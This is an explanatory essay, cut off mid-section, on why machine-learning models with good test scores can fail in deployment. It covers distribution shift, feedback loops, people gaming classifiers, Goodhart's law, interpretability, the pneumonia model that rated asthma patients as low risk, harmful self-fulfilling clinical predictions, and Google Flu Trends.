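# When Machine-Learning Objectives Diverge from Their Purpose: Changing Environments, Feedback Loops and Gaming

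## How a model's training objective and its purpose come apart

Supervised learning builds a predictive model from past examples with known outcomes, such as a bank's records of old loans or a hospital's records of former patients. Each record holds features, the facts available when the prediction is made (an applicant's income, a patient's age), and a label, the outcome to predict (whether the applicant repaid, whether the patient survived). A learning algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the label well from the features. The bank or hospital then applies the rule to new people whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

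"Good" has a numerical meaning here. A loss function puts a number on each mistake, for instance the square of the difference between the predicted and the actual outcome. The model, written $f$, contains adjustable numbers called parameters, written $\theta$, and training is a search for the parameter values that make the average loss over $n$ past examples as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

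Here $x_i$ is the features of example $i$ and $y_i$ is its label. The average loss is the training objective. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a proposal for a general theory of interpretable models, starts from much the same formula but cautions that the formula "says little about the nature of the end function". Two models with quite different inner workings can reach the same loss.

A model with many parameters can score well on its training examples by memorising them, which statisticians call overfitting. Developers check for this by setting some records aside before training, usually at random, and measuring the model's loss on these held-out test data. A random split gives both sets the same distribution, meaning the same mix of cases and the same relation between features and outcomes. The test score is therefore a fair estimate of the model's error on new records from that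 distribution. Anyone who relies on this estimate in deployment also assumes that future applicants will resemble those in the existing records.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates the assumption with a deliberately silly example. A lender finds that applicants who wore Oxfords, a formal leather shoe, defaulted on their loans less often than applicants who wore sneakers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the two groups are the same size and that 5% of the Oxford wearers defaulted, compared with 20% of the sneaker wearers. The pattern also holds in the test data, so the lender starts approving everyone in Oxfords and rejecting everyone in sneakers.

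The training objective in this example is prediction error on past loans. The intended objective, which is what the people who deploy the model want from it, is fewer bad loans. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Shoes are a proxy for an applicant's ability and willingness to repay. The test score is also a proxy, because the lender cares about error on old records only as a sign of how the next loans will turn out.

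### Three ways a good test score can mislead

The environment may change for reasons unrelated to the model. If law firms and banks relax their dress codes, for example, well-paid applicants start to arrive in sneakers, and the lender turns away good customers. A non-stationary environment is one in which the relation between features and outcomes changes over time, and a distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works on predictions that alter their own environment, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call shifts with outside causes exogenous and give population ageing as an example. They also distinguish a change in the mix of cases from a change in what the features mean. The lender's rule may keep working if more sneaker wearers apply but they default at the same rate as before, whereas it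 fails if sneakers stop indicating default.

A feedback loop arises when a model's outputs influence the data later used to judge or retrain it. Suppose the lender accepts sneaker wearers but charges them a higher interest rate. The higher payments push some of them into default, so the forecast comes true partly because the lender acted on it. Fybish and Susnjak also use high interest rates as an example of a self-fulfilling prediction. Their example of a self-negating prediction is a hospital that predicts a discharged patient will soon be back, arranges follow-up care, and so prevents the return. Researchers call both performative prediction, because the prediction influences the outcome. Measured accuracy is a poor guide in both cases, because defaults caused by the higher rate count as correct predictions and returns prevented by follow-up care count as errors.

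The people being scored may also adapt. Suppose applicants hear about the rule and buy Oxfords. On the invented figures, the lender now approves everybody, and 12.5 in 100 default instead of the 5 expected from the old records. The applicants have gamed the model, which means they have changed what it measures about them without changing what the measurement was supposed to indicate, in this case their finances. An applicant who pays off old debts to impress the lender is not gaming the model, because doing so makes that person a safer borrower. Strategic classification is the theory of classifiers whose subjects can change their features, by spending money or effort, to get a better result.

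Real cases often mix these causes, but two questions help to separate them. The first is whether the shift would have happened if nobody had used the model. If it would have, the cause is a changing environment. If not, the second question is whether the people being scored acted in order to change their result. The borrower who bought Oxfords did, so that is gaming. The borrower who defaults because of a high interest rate is instead part of a feedback loop, since the default was not an attempt to change the score.

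### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, a well-known maxim about gaming, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by monetary targets. Each bank tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far shown the most stable relation to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that appears to reproduce Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated the law in its popular form, which is that a measure stops being reliable once people turn it into a target.

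The history in that post already shows the difference between outside change and a response to control. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened monetary relations anyway. But Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. He explained that when the method of control changes, the people under control have an incentive to adjust their behaviour to it.

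Goodhart later applied the law to machine learning himself. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, imagine a statistician who fits a linear model to honest past data and publishes it. Future applicants can then inflate their features at a cost. Take the simplest version, with one feature, a positive weight $\beta$ on it, and a cost of $ca^2/2$ for inflating it by an amount $a$. The applicant gains $\beta a$ in predicted score, so the best choice is the $a$ that maximises

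$$\beta a - \frac{c a^2}{2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad a^* = \frac{\beta}{c}.$$

The prediction is then too high by $\beta a^* = \beta^2/c$. Doubling the weight on a feature quadruples the error, because applicants manipulate twice as much and each unit of manipulation raises the prediction twice as much. In this simple model the statistician can foresee the error and subtract $\beta^2/c$ from every prediction. This restores accuracy, though applicants still bear the cost of manipulation that no longer benefits them. The correction requires knowing the cost of manipulation and, in this version, requires that cost to be the same for everyone. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by other economists in which differences between people make a full correction impossible.

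Many writers use Goodhart's law more broadly. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as any case in which optimisation makes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy collapse, and they sort these effects into four kinds. The regressional kind needs no strategic behaviour. If a measure equals the goal plus random noise, selecting the highest measurements also selects for lucky noise, so the goal will on average fall short of the measure. The extremal kind occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where the old relation no longer holds. The causal kind comes from the controller's own intervention. For example, a planner who uses wind-speed records to site a great many windmills slows the wind, so the records no longer describe it. In the adversarial kind, which includes gaming, other agents with their own goals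 cause the collapse.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) goes further and counts overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law. It shows mathematically that the harm from selecting hard on a measure depends on the noise in that measure. If the noise is normally distributed, hard selection does little damage. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the top-scoring options, those with higher scores can be worse.

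These extensions are useful for studying optimisation, but the law still does not cover every misleading test score. A new fashion for sneakers falls outside even Manheim and Garrabrant's broad definition, because no optimisation caused it. Some feedback fits the definition, as the windmills do, but a lender whose interest rates cause defaults need not be trying to push any measure up. The law's original wording, with its "pressure" and "control purposes", fits changing fashions and feedback less well than it fits people who respond to being scored.

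### Lipton's argument from mismatch

Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out what a model relies on and how it reaches its outputs. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) concluded that people want it when the formal objective of supervised learning, which is performance on test data, doesn't match the real consequences of deploying a model.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that an evaluator can compute any supervised model's accuracy from its predictions and the true labels alone. If people have the score and still ask for an interpretation, they presumably want something that predictions and labels do not contain. The later journal version gives the example of a set of photographs in which basketballs are the only orange objects. A classifier can learn to label everything orange a basketball and still do well on held-out photographs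 from the same set. A classifier that had learned the ball's shape and seams would do equally well, and no metric computed from predictions and labels on those photographs could distinguish them.

Some of the missing objectives are hard to formalise. An employer wants a hiring algorithm to serve productivity, ethics and legality together, but nobody has a formula for ethics. A medical researcher may want to find causes, but a model can minimise error using only correlations. Other objectives concern conditions after deployment. Lipton mentions shifting customer tastes, borrowers who game their credit ratings, and a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk because they had received more aggressive treatment.

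A demand for explanation is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that a model's training objective is missing something. Lipton allows that some people just feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose, and their demand would not be evidence of a missing objective. It matters more in practice that a mismatch between objective and purpose can exist where nobody has thought to ask for an explanation.

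Lipton examined the demand for interpretability, but he did not claim that interpretability supplies what the score leaves out. He found that researchers used the word for several different things, often without defining it, and he judged most of the techniques then under study a poor match for the pressing problems of deployed systems. For some problems he suggested a more direct remedy, a richer loss function that brings the training objective closer to the intended one. Ten years later, interpretability methods still do not meet the demand. *The Standard Interpretable Model* treats the formal conditions that make a model interpretable as an unsettled question. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for interpretability as a kind of testing, but they qualify the argument with the words "If we trusted interpretability". They argue that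 to earn that trust, interpretability methods must produce claims that others can reproduce and could prove false, and that predict how a model will behave.

### Transparent models and post hoc explanations

Much of the confusion Lipton found comes from using one word for two different things. One is transparency, which means that people can read and check the model's own structure. Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. A person may be able to work through the whole calculation by hand in reasonable time. Each part may have a plain meaning, such as a branch in a decision tree for patients with blood pressure above 150. Or mathematicians may understand the training procedure well enough to prove that it settles on a single solution. Choosing a simple type of model does not guarantee transparency. No one can grasp a linear model with thousands of features as a whole, and its weights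 can shift with the choice of features. For instance, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age or infancy.

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. It might be a sentence of text, a heat map of the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer, or a list of similar past cases. Post hoc explanations let developers keep an opaque model and its accuracy, but they may be wrong about the model. Lipton describes a system in which a second model learns to put a game-playing program's strategy into words by imitating explanations from human players. Its output can sound right without describing what the program did, and developers who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may end up with "misleading but plausible explanations".

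The shoe example shows that even a faithful reading of a model has a limit. Anyone who opened the lender's model would see at once that it relied on footwear, and might well object. But they would need information from outside the model to know whether fashions were about to change or how cheaply applicants could buy Oxfords.

### Incomplete problems

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that the need for explanation arises when the formal problem leaves something out, which they call incompleteness. One of their examples is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. Lipton reasons in the other direction, inferring from the demand for interpretation that something is missing from the formal problem.

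They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it. The same is true of the uncertainty that comes from a small training set. Incompleteness produces an unquantified bias, because the formal problem leaves out something that matters. For example, a lender can put error bars on a default rate estimated from last year's records, but those error bars don't include the chance that applicants will change their shoes.

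Some systems therefore need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt those whose errors have no serious consequences and those, like postal-code sorting, where long study and real use justify trust in the results. For the rest, they present explanation as one of several ways to reveal the gaps, and they want evidence that it works. Their most demanding test has real users do the real task and measures whether the explanation helps them, for example, to find more errors. The least demanding test uses no people and scores a formal property, such as how few features a model uses. This property is also a proxy, so a model can score well on it without helping anyone.

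Five questions apply to any deployed model. What did the learning algorithm optimise? What did the people who deployed the model want? Did the gap between the two arise from outside change, feedback, gaming, or some mixture of these? What revealed the gap? Did inspecting the model reveal it, or could inspection have revealed it, given what the inspectors knew about the model's environment?

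## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Each model estimated a patient's probability of dying. Doctors would admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less than a hospital stay and is safer for people at low risk. The researchers hoped to cut admissions without causing more deaths, and planned a clinical trial. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project team decided not to use its most accurate model on patients.

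That model was a neural network, which passes a patient's features through too many layers of weighted sums for a person to follow. The team had also trained a rule learner, which was less accurate but produced if-then rules that anyone could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the researchers showed this rule to the doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in a pneumonia patient, so hospitals had probably admitted these patients at once, some of them straight to intensive care. People with asthma probably also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Fast, aggressive treatment had then brought their death rate below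 everyone else's. The 2015 paper presents the intensive-care explanation as fact, whereas Caruana's 2017 account qualifies it with "probably". Neither reports how many asthma patients went to intensive care.

### Why the team rejected the neural network

The team compared its models by AUC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take at random one patient who died and one who survived. AUC is the probability that the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died, with a tie counting as half:

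$$\text{AUC} = P\big(f(x_{\text{died}}) > f(x_{\text{survived}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(f(x_{\text{died}}) = f(x_{\text{survived}})\big)$$

AUC measures discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients who die from those who survive. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUC doesn't measure calibration, which is whether about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% die. Halving every prediction would ruin a model's calibration but leave its AUC unchanged.

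The neural network had an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. On another dataset, the gap was only about 0.02. The team chose logistic regression despite its lower AUC. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but a person could find the weight on asthma and change it from negative to zero or positive.

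The team could also have repaired the neural network. Caruana and colleagues list three ways: retrain it without the asthma patients, delete the asthma feature, or relabel the asthma patients as deaths. But the team worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, if hospitals had also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might rate pregnancy as protective, and no one would know until doctors started sending pregnant women home.

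The team inferred that the network had learned the asthma pattern, because the pattern was in the records and a much weaker program had learned it. Nobody had found the pattern by inspecting the network itself. The inference was sensible, and the case shows that a readable model can expose a problem in the data that also affects an unreadable one, provided the readable model learns the pattern too.

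Some of the network's 0.09 advantage in AUC may have come from patterns that would mislead doctors in the trial. The team had measured AUC on patients who had already received treatment, and on such records a model scores higher by predicting that asthma patients survive. Giving up AUC was still a risk, because a model that ranks patients badly can also harm them.

### A model that doctors can read and edit

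Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a method meant to be both accurate and readable. The dataset covers 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. In a later set of slides, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana dates its collection to 1989. The dataset has 46 features for each patient, including age, medical history, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained on 9,847 patients and held out 4,352 for testing.

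The method is called a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The label $y$ is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for a survivor, so $E[y]$ is the probability of death, $p$. The function $g$ converts that probability into log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, a scale on which contributions can be added. The constant $\beta_0$ sets the baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve for a single feature, and each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Every $f_j$ is a straight line in ordinary logistic regression, but in a GA2M it can bend or jump to fit the data.

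The algorithm fits the single-feature curves first. It then searches the remaining error for useful pairs of features and ranks them. In the pneumonia model it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms. A reviewer can view each single-feature term as a line graph and each pair as a heat map.

On the age graph, for instance, the horizontal axis is age and the vertical axis is the amount that the model adds to the log odds of death. The curve stays near −0.25 up to the age of 50 and climbs to about +0.35 by 85. On the temperature graph a fever above 41.5°C adds at least a full point. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Consider an 86-year-old with such a fever whose other terms all happen to be zero. The total is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, and the predicted risk is

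$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.85}} \approx 0.30.$$

The graph for asthma has two values, yes and no, and the score for "yes" was again below zero. A reviewer can delete the term by setting it to zero for everyone, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not change the average risk score.

Readability cost no accuracy on these data. Caruana and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, and reported these AUC values:

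| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM (single-feature curves only) | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and are hard to interpret. The pneumonia scores differ by at most 0.02. The table doesn't include the old neural network, but it had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this dataset, which puts it level with the GA2M.

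The graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death. Nobody had questioned these two terms in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and said they would edit or remove both terms if further investigation confirmed this. Caruana's slides also include heart disease and an obstructed airway among such terms. The old rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the project team had no warning of these two problems.

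Caruana argues that removing the asthma column before training does not solve the problem. Other features, such as wheezing, can carry some of the same information, and the model would then spread the asthma effect over terms where a reviewer would be less likely to notice it. In his slides, he recommends keeping every suspect feature during training, so that the effect is concentrated in one visible term, and then editing that term.

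### Correct for the records, wrong for the decision

A model can match the records exactly and still lead to bad decisions, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a hospital has admitted every pneumonia patient and sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. It then starts using a model and treats at home anyone whose predicted risk of death is below 6%.

| Patients | Risk in the records | Risk if sent home | Decision | Deaths per 1,000, before and after |
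|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, otherwise healthy | 2% | 2% | Home | 20, then 20 |
| With asthma | 5% | 25% | Home | 50, then 250 |
| Elderly, with heart failure | 20% | 35% | Hospital | 200, then 200 |

The model predicts a 5% risk of death for asthma patients, and 5% of the asthma patients in the held-out records died, so no test on those records could show that the prediction was wrong. But 5% is the risk with intensive care, and the hospital uses it to decide who can go without hospital care. Under this policy, 200 more of every 1,000 asthma patients die.

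An insurer could use the same prediction safely. Caruana points out that a company estimating how many of its customers will survive needs the death rate under the care they actually get, and that a model without the asthma effect would estimate that rate less accurately. The insurer's prediction stays accurate as long as hospitals keep treating asthma patients as they did before.

Editing the asthma term helps, but reviewers cannot work out from these records how large the edit should be, so they have to rely on medical judgement or other data. If a reviewer set the term to zero, a young patient with asthma and no other illness would get the same 2% predicted risk as healthy young people and would still be sent home. If this patient's real risk at home were 10%, the reviewer would instead have to make asthma add about 1.7 points of log odds. The edited model would also score worse on the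 held-out records, because asthma patients in those records did survive more often.

This case is a feedback loop because deaths would rise if the hospital acted on the prediction. The prediction would negate itself, since doctors who relied on a forecast of low risk would withdraw the treatment that had kept the risk low. The project team found the problem in the 1990s, before this could happen to any patients.

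### What the reviewers brought to the graphs

The asthma episode is often used to argue for interpretable models, and it is strong evidence in one respect, because inspection revealed the gap before deployment when the test score could not. Caruana remarks that a person needs no medical training to find the asthma rule odd. Explaining it was harder, because the rule gave only the direction of the effect and did not mention treatment. The doctors supplied the reason because they knew how hospitals treat people with asthma. Without them, the researchers might have taken the rule for a statistical accident, or even a discovery about asthma.

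Interpreting other graphs from the same model depends heavily on outside knowledge. The predicted risk jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement around 65 may change people's insurance and their willingness to see a doctor, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, though they say the jump at 86 may be an artefact. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no patients in that range. Whoever prepared the records had entered every normal heart rate as 0. The researchers could confirm this by looking at the data, but their explanations for the jumps in risk at 67 and 86 remain guesses, as does their suspicion about chest pain. They write that the model's explanations of its own predictions are accurate but still based on correlation.

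A more serious weakness is that reviewers look for terms that surprise them. The asthma term was surprising because it lowered the predicted risk. Suppose instead that heart failure adds 0.3 points to the risk score in the records, where patients received good care, but would add 1.5 points if doctors sent the same patients home. Nobody would object to the term, because doctors expect heart failure to raise the risk, but the model would badly understate the danger of staying at home. Experiments can test whether people reliably notice even the surprising faults when they see an explanation.

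Larger models are also harder to inspect. A team can go through 56 graphs in an afternoon, but the readmission model had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues did not try to examine it as a whole. For three patients, they showed the six terms that contributed most to the prediction. This can help a doctor understand one case, but a team could easily miss a harmful term that matters only for a small group of patients.

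### Models that stay accurate while they harm patients

In the invented example, a hospital that kept checking its model would eventually see the damage. Asthma patients would die at five times the predicted rate, and the AUC would fall because the model ranked them among the safest. Such checks would not reveal the harm from some other models. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre decides to reserve the treatment for the patients with the best chance of surviving for six months, and builds a model that predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

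A hypothetical example shows how the model's AUC can rise while more patients die. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of another 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it. While the centre treats everyone, the model's AUC is about 0.65. Once the centre follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more of them die within six months. The difference in survival between the groups widens from 30 percentage points to 50, which raises the AUC to about 0.75.

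The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use predictions in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. They do not claim that the score has harmed anyone. In their numerical experiments with moderate treatment effects, a harmful policy could raise the AUC by more than 0.1.

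They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. Whether a rise in AUC indicates harm or benefit depends on what doctors did before deployment. Suppose they used to treat everyone and now treat only patients with a good outlook. Treatment of the good-outlook group has not changed, so a wider gap in outcomes between the two groups must mean that the other patients are doing worse. If doctors used to treat no one, only the good-outlook group's treatment has changed, and a wider gap means that those patients are doing better.

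The reverse happens with helpful self-negating predictions, such as a forecast of readmission that prompts follow-up care. The high-risk patients' outcomes become more like other patients' outcomes, so the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw a policy that was helping patients.

Checking calibration does not solve this problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, then using it made no difference to outcomes. Good calibration at both times means that the prediction for each group equals the group's death rate under both the old treatment and the new one. Those two rates can be equal only if the group's treatment stayed the same or the change had no effect.

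These proofs cover a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature, an earlier policy that treated either everyone or no one, and a mix of patients that does not change. In a real hospital several things change at once, and the AUC may fall for reasons unrelated to treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore suggest interpreting AUC changes this way only to check models that hospitals have already deployed without proper evaluation. They also criticize guidance from the American and European medicines regulators, which calls for monitoring after deployment but concentrates on predictive performance. Predictive performance can look good while patients are dying unnecessarily.

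### Retraining after care has changed

Hospitals often respond to a drop in accuracy by retraining the model on recent records. This makes sense when the cause lies outside the model. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) mentions a hospital that temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts when the first wave of COVID-19 changed the pattern of alerts. But if the model has changed patients' care, recent records have the same problem as the asthma records. Suppose a patient arrives with alarming test results, the model raises an alert, and doctors save the patient's life. The record then shows alarming results followed by survival. A new model trained on many such records will underestimate the danger of those results.

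Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this process in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023, using data from 130,000 critical care admissions at two American health systems. They fixed each model's sensitivity at 90%, so that it flagged 90% of the patients who went on to have the bad outcome. They then measured its specificity, the share of the other patients it correctly left unflagged. ACP Internist reports that a model for predicting death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. If specificity fell from 80% to 60%, for example, false alarms would double from 200 to 400 per 1,000 patients who survived.

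One model can also distort the data for another. In a second scenario, the simulated hospital used a model that predicted kidney injury, then trained another to predict death. By preventing kidney injuries, the hospital had also prevented some of the deaths that follow them, and the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When the hospital used both models together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, an announcement from the lead researchers' institution, Vaid urges hospitals to record which patients a prediction has affected. Without that record, nobody can distinguish patients who were saved by an alert from those who were never in danger.

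The size of these losses depends on how often the simulated alerts changed a patient's outcome, and evidence from a working hospital suggests a smaller effect. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examines CHARTwatch, a model that has been used since October 2020 to predict which patients will deteriorate on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. The researchers followed 100 consecutive alerts by surveying clinicians and reviewing patients' charts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and their agreement was correlated with whether they took further action. The researchers then ran retraining experiments under a range of assumptions. The assumption closest to their observations was that an alert saves the patient about 10% of the time. They estimated that each retraining shifts the AUC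 by less than 2%, but that the shifts add up over successive rounds.

This is reassuring about a single update of one model. But the contamination is small partly because most alerts do not change what happens to the patient. A more effective alert would save more people and also contaminate the records more. Colacci and colleagues suggest removing from the retraining data the patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, and they report that this may help. However, this discards ordinary false alarms along with the rescued patients, so every remaining patient with an alert got worse. A model trained on such records could overstate the danger.

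Few other studies follow hospital models long enough to show such effects. The systematic review *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found 20 studies, only two of which evaluated a tool after clinical deployment rather than during its introduction. One of the two consisted of interviews with 16 emergency clinicians about usability and workflow. The theory of performative prediction addresses whether repeated retraining eventually stabilizes or keeps drifting.

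### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A different reply to the asthma problem is to change what the model predicts. The pneumonia models estimated $p(Y=1 \mid x)$, the probability that a patient with features $x$ dies under whatever care such patients usually get. To decide who can safely go home, a doctor needs $p(Y_{\text{home}}=1 \mid x)$, the probability that the patient would die if treated at home. Statisticians call this prediction under intervention. The benefit of admission is the difference between two such risks:

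$$p(Y_{\text{home}}=1 \mid x) - p(Y_{\text{hospital}}=1 \mid x)$$

In the invented pneumonia example, the benefit of hospital admission is 20 percentage points for asthma patients, 15 for elderly patients with heart failure and zero for healthy young people. Asthma patients benefit most, yet a hospital following the original model would send them home.

Unlike reading the model term by term, asking which treatment produced the outcomes in the records raises the problem for asthma, chest pain, pregnancy and every other feature at once, including those whose graphs look normal. A team can also ask this before training any model, and can ask it about a neural network as easily as about a GA2M.

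Answering the question is much harder, because if hospitals admitted nearly everyone with asthma, the records contain almost no information about what happens to such patients at home. The few who did go home may have been the mildest cases. Suppose doctors sent home 20 asthma patients they judged to be barely ill, and one died. That 5% death rate would be a poor estimate of the risk other asthma patients would face at home. The patients' condition influenced both their treatment and their outcome, which statisticians call confounding.

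Confounding also undermines a simple way to monitor a deployed model. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis. Doctors tend to give antibiotics to the patients at highest risk, so if a hospital checks the system's predictions using only patients who received standard care and no antibiotics, the sample is unrepresentative and the AUC is biased.

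According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, prediction under intervention requires either a large randomised trial with detailed information about patients before treatment, or ordinary records that include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. Trials are often impossible because it is usually unethical to withhold care at random from people who may need it. With ordinary records, someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether anything important is missing. The causal approach therefore still needs the doctors who explained the asthma rule, but modellers ask them a more useful question at an earlier stage.

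Models that recommend treatments face the same difficulty. The review *Precision medicine in sepsis* discusses the AI Clinician, a model that used past records to estimate the best doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to its suggestions died less often. The review cautions that this association does not show that following the suggestions would save lives, and calls for randomised comparisons.

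Van Amsterdam and colleagues also regard a trial as the best test of any model that guides treatment. They recommend giving the model to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have it. Such a trial measures deaths directly, so it would count the harm to asthma patients even if nobody had noticed the asthma term. But models are often updated, and a trial for every update would be slow and expensive. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) gives conditions under which data from an earlier trial can bound the effect of a new, untested version.

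## Google Flu Trends and search habits that changed

A model can also go wrong when its predictions don't change how anyone is treated. From 2008 to 2015, Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate flu levels, first in the United States and eventually in 29 countries. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already collected weekly reports from doctors on the share of patients with a flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat, but took one to two weeks to publish the figures. Google's estimates were about a day old, and its engineers hoped the head start would help officials respond to outbreaks.

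Google Flu Trends was trained to match the CDC's past figures, but its purpose was to give early, accurate warning of flu. The CDC's figures are themselves a proxy, because they measure flu-like illness. Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011) point out in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* that flu-like illness does not necessarily track infections with the flu virus.

### How Google chose the search terms

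Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, started with the 50 million most common American queries and made no assumption about which ones concerned flu. They calculated each query's weekly share of all searches in each region. They tested every query on its own, fitting a model to some weeks of CDC data and measuring the correlation between the model's estimates and the CDC's figures in the other weeks. Four such splits in each of nine regions gave 36 correlations per query, and they ranked the queries by the average.

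Next they combined the top-ranked queries and found that the best 45 together fit held-out data most closely. All 45 concerned flu or related illnesses, remedies and complications. The rest of the top 100 included queries about high school basketball, which Americans play during the flu season. The fit dropped steeply after they added the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

The final model had a single input:

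$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{Q}{1-Q} + \varepsilon$$

Here $P$ is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, $Q$ is the 45 queries' combined share of searches, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The engineers fitted the two coefficients to 1,152 data points, one for each of 128 weeks in nine regions. The estimates for 42 later weeks, which they had kept out of all previous steps, had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

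The test score was excellent, but every week in the training data came from an ordinary flu season. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't be sure how people would search in a pandemic, and warned that worried healthy people might search for flu and inflate the estimates.

### A missed pandemic, then two years of overestimates

The first failure was an underestimate. In April 2009 a new H1N1 flu virus, known as swine flu, reached the United States. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) found in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that Google's national estimates showed no unusual flu activity from May to August. In New York City, flu-like illness peaked at 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%. Nationally, Google detected about 3% of the excess illness that the CDC's network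 recorded in the spring wave.

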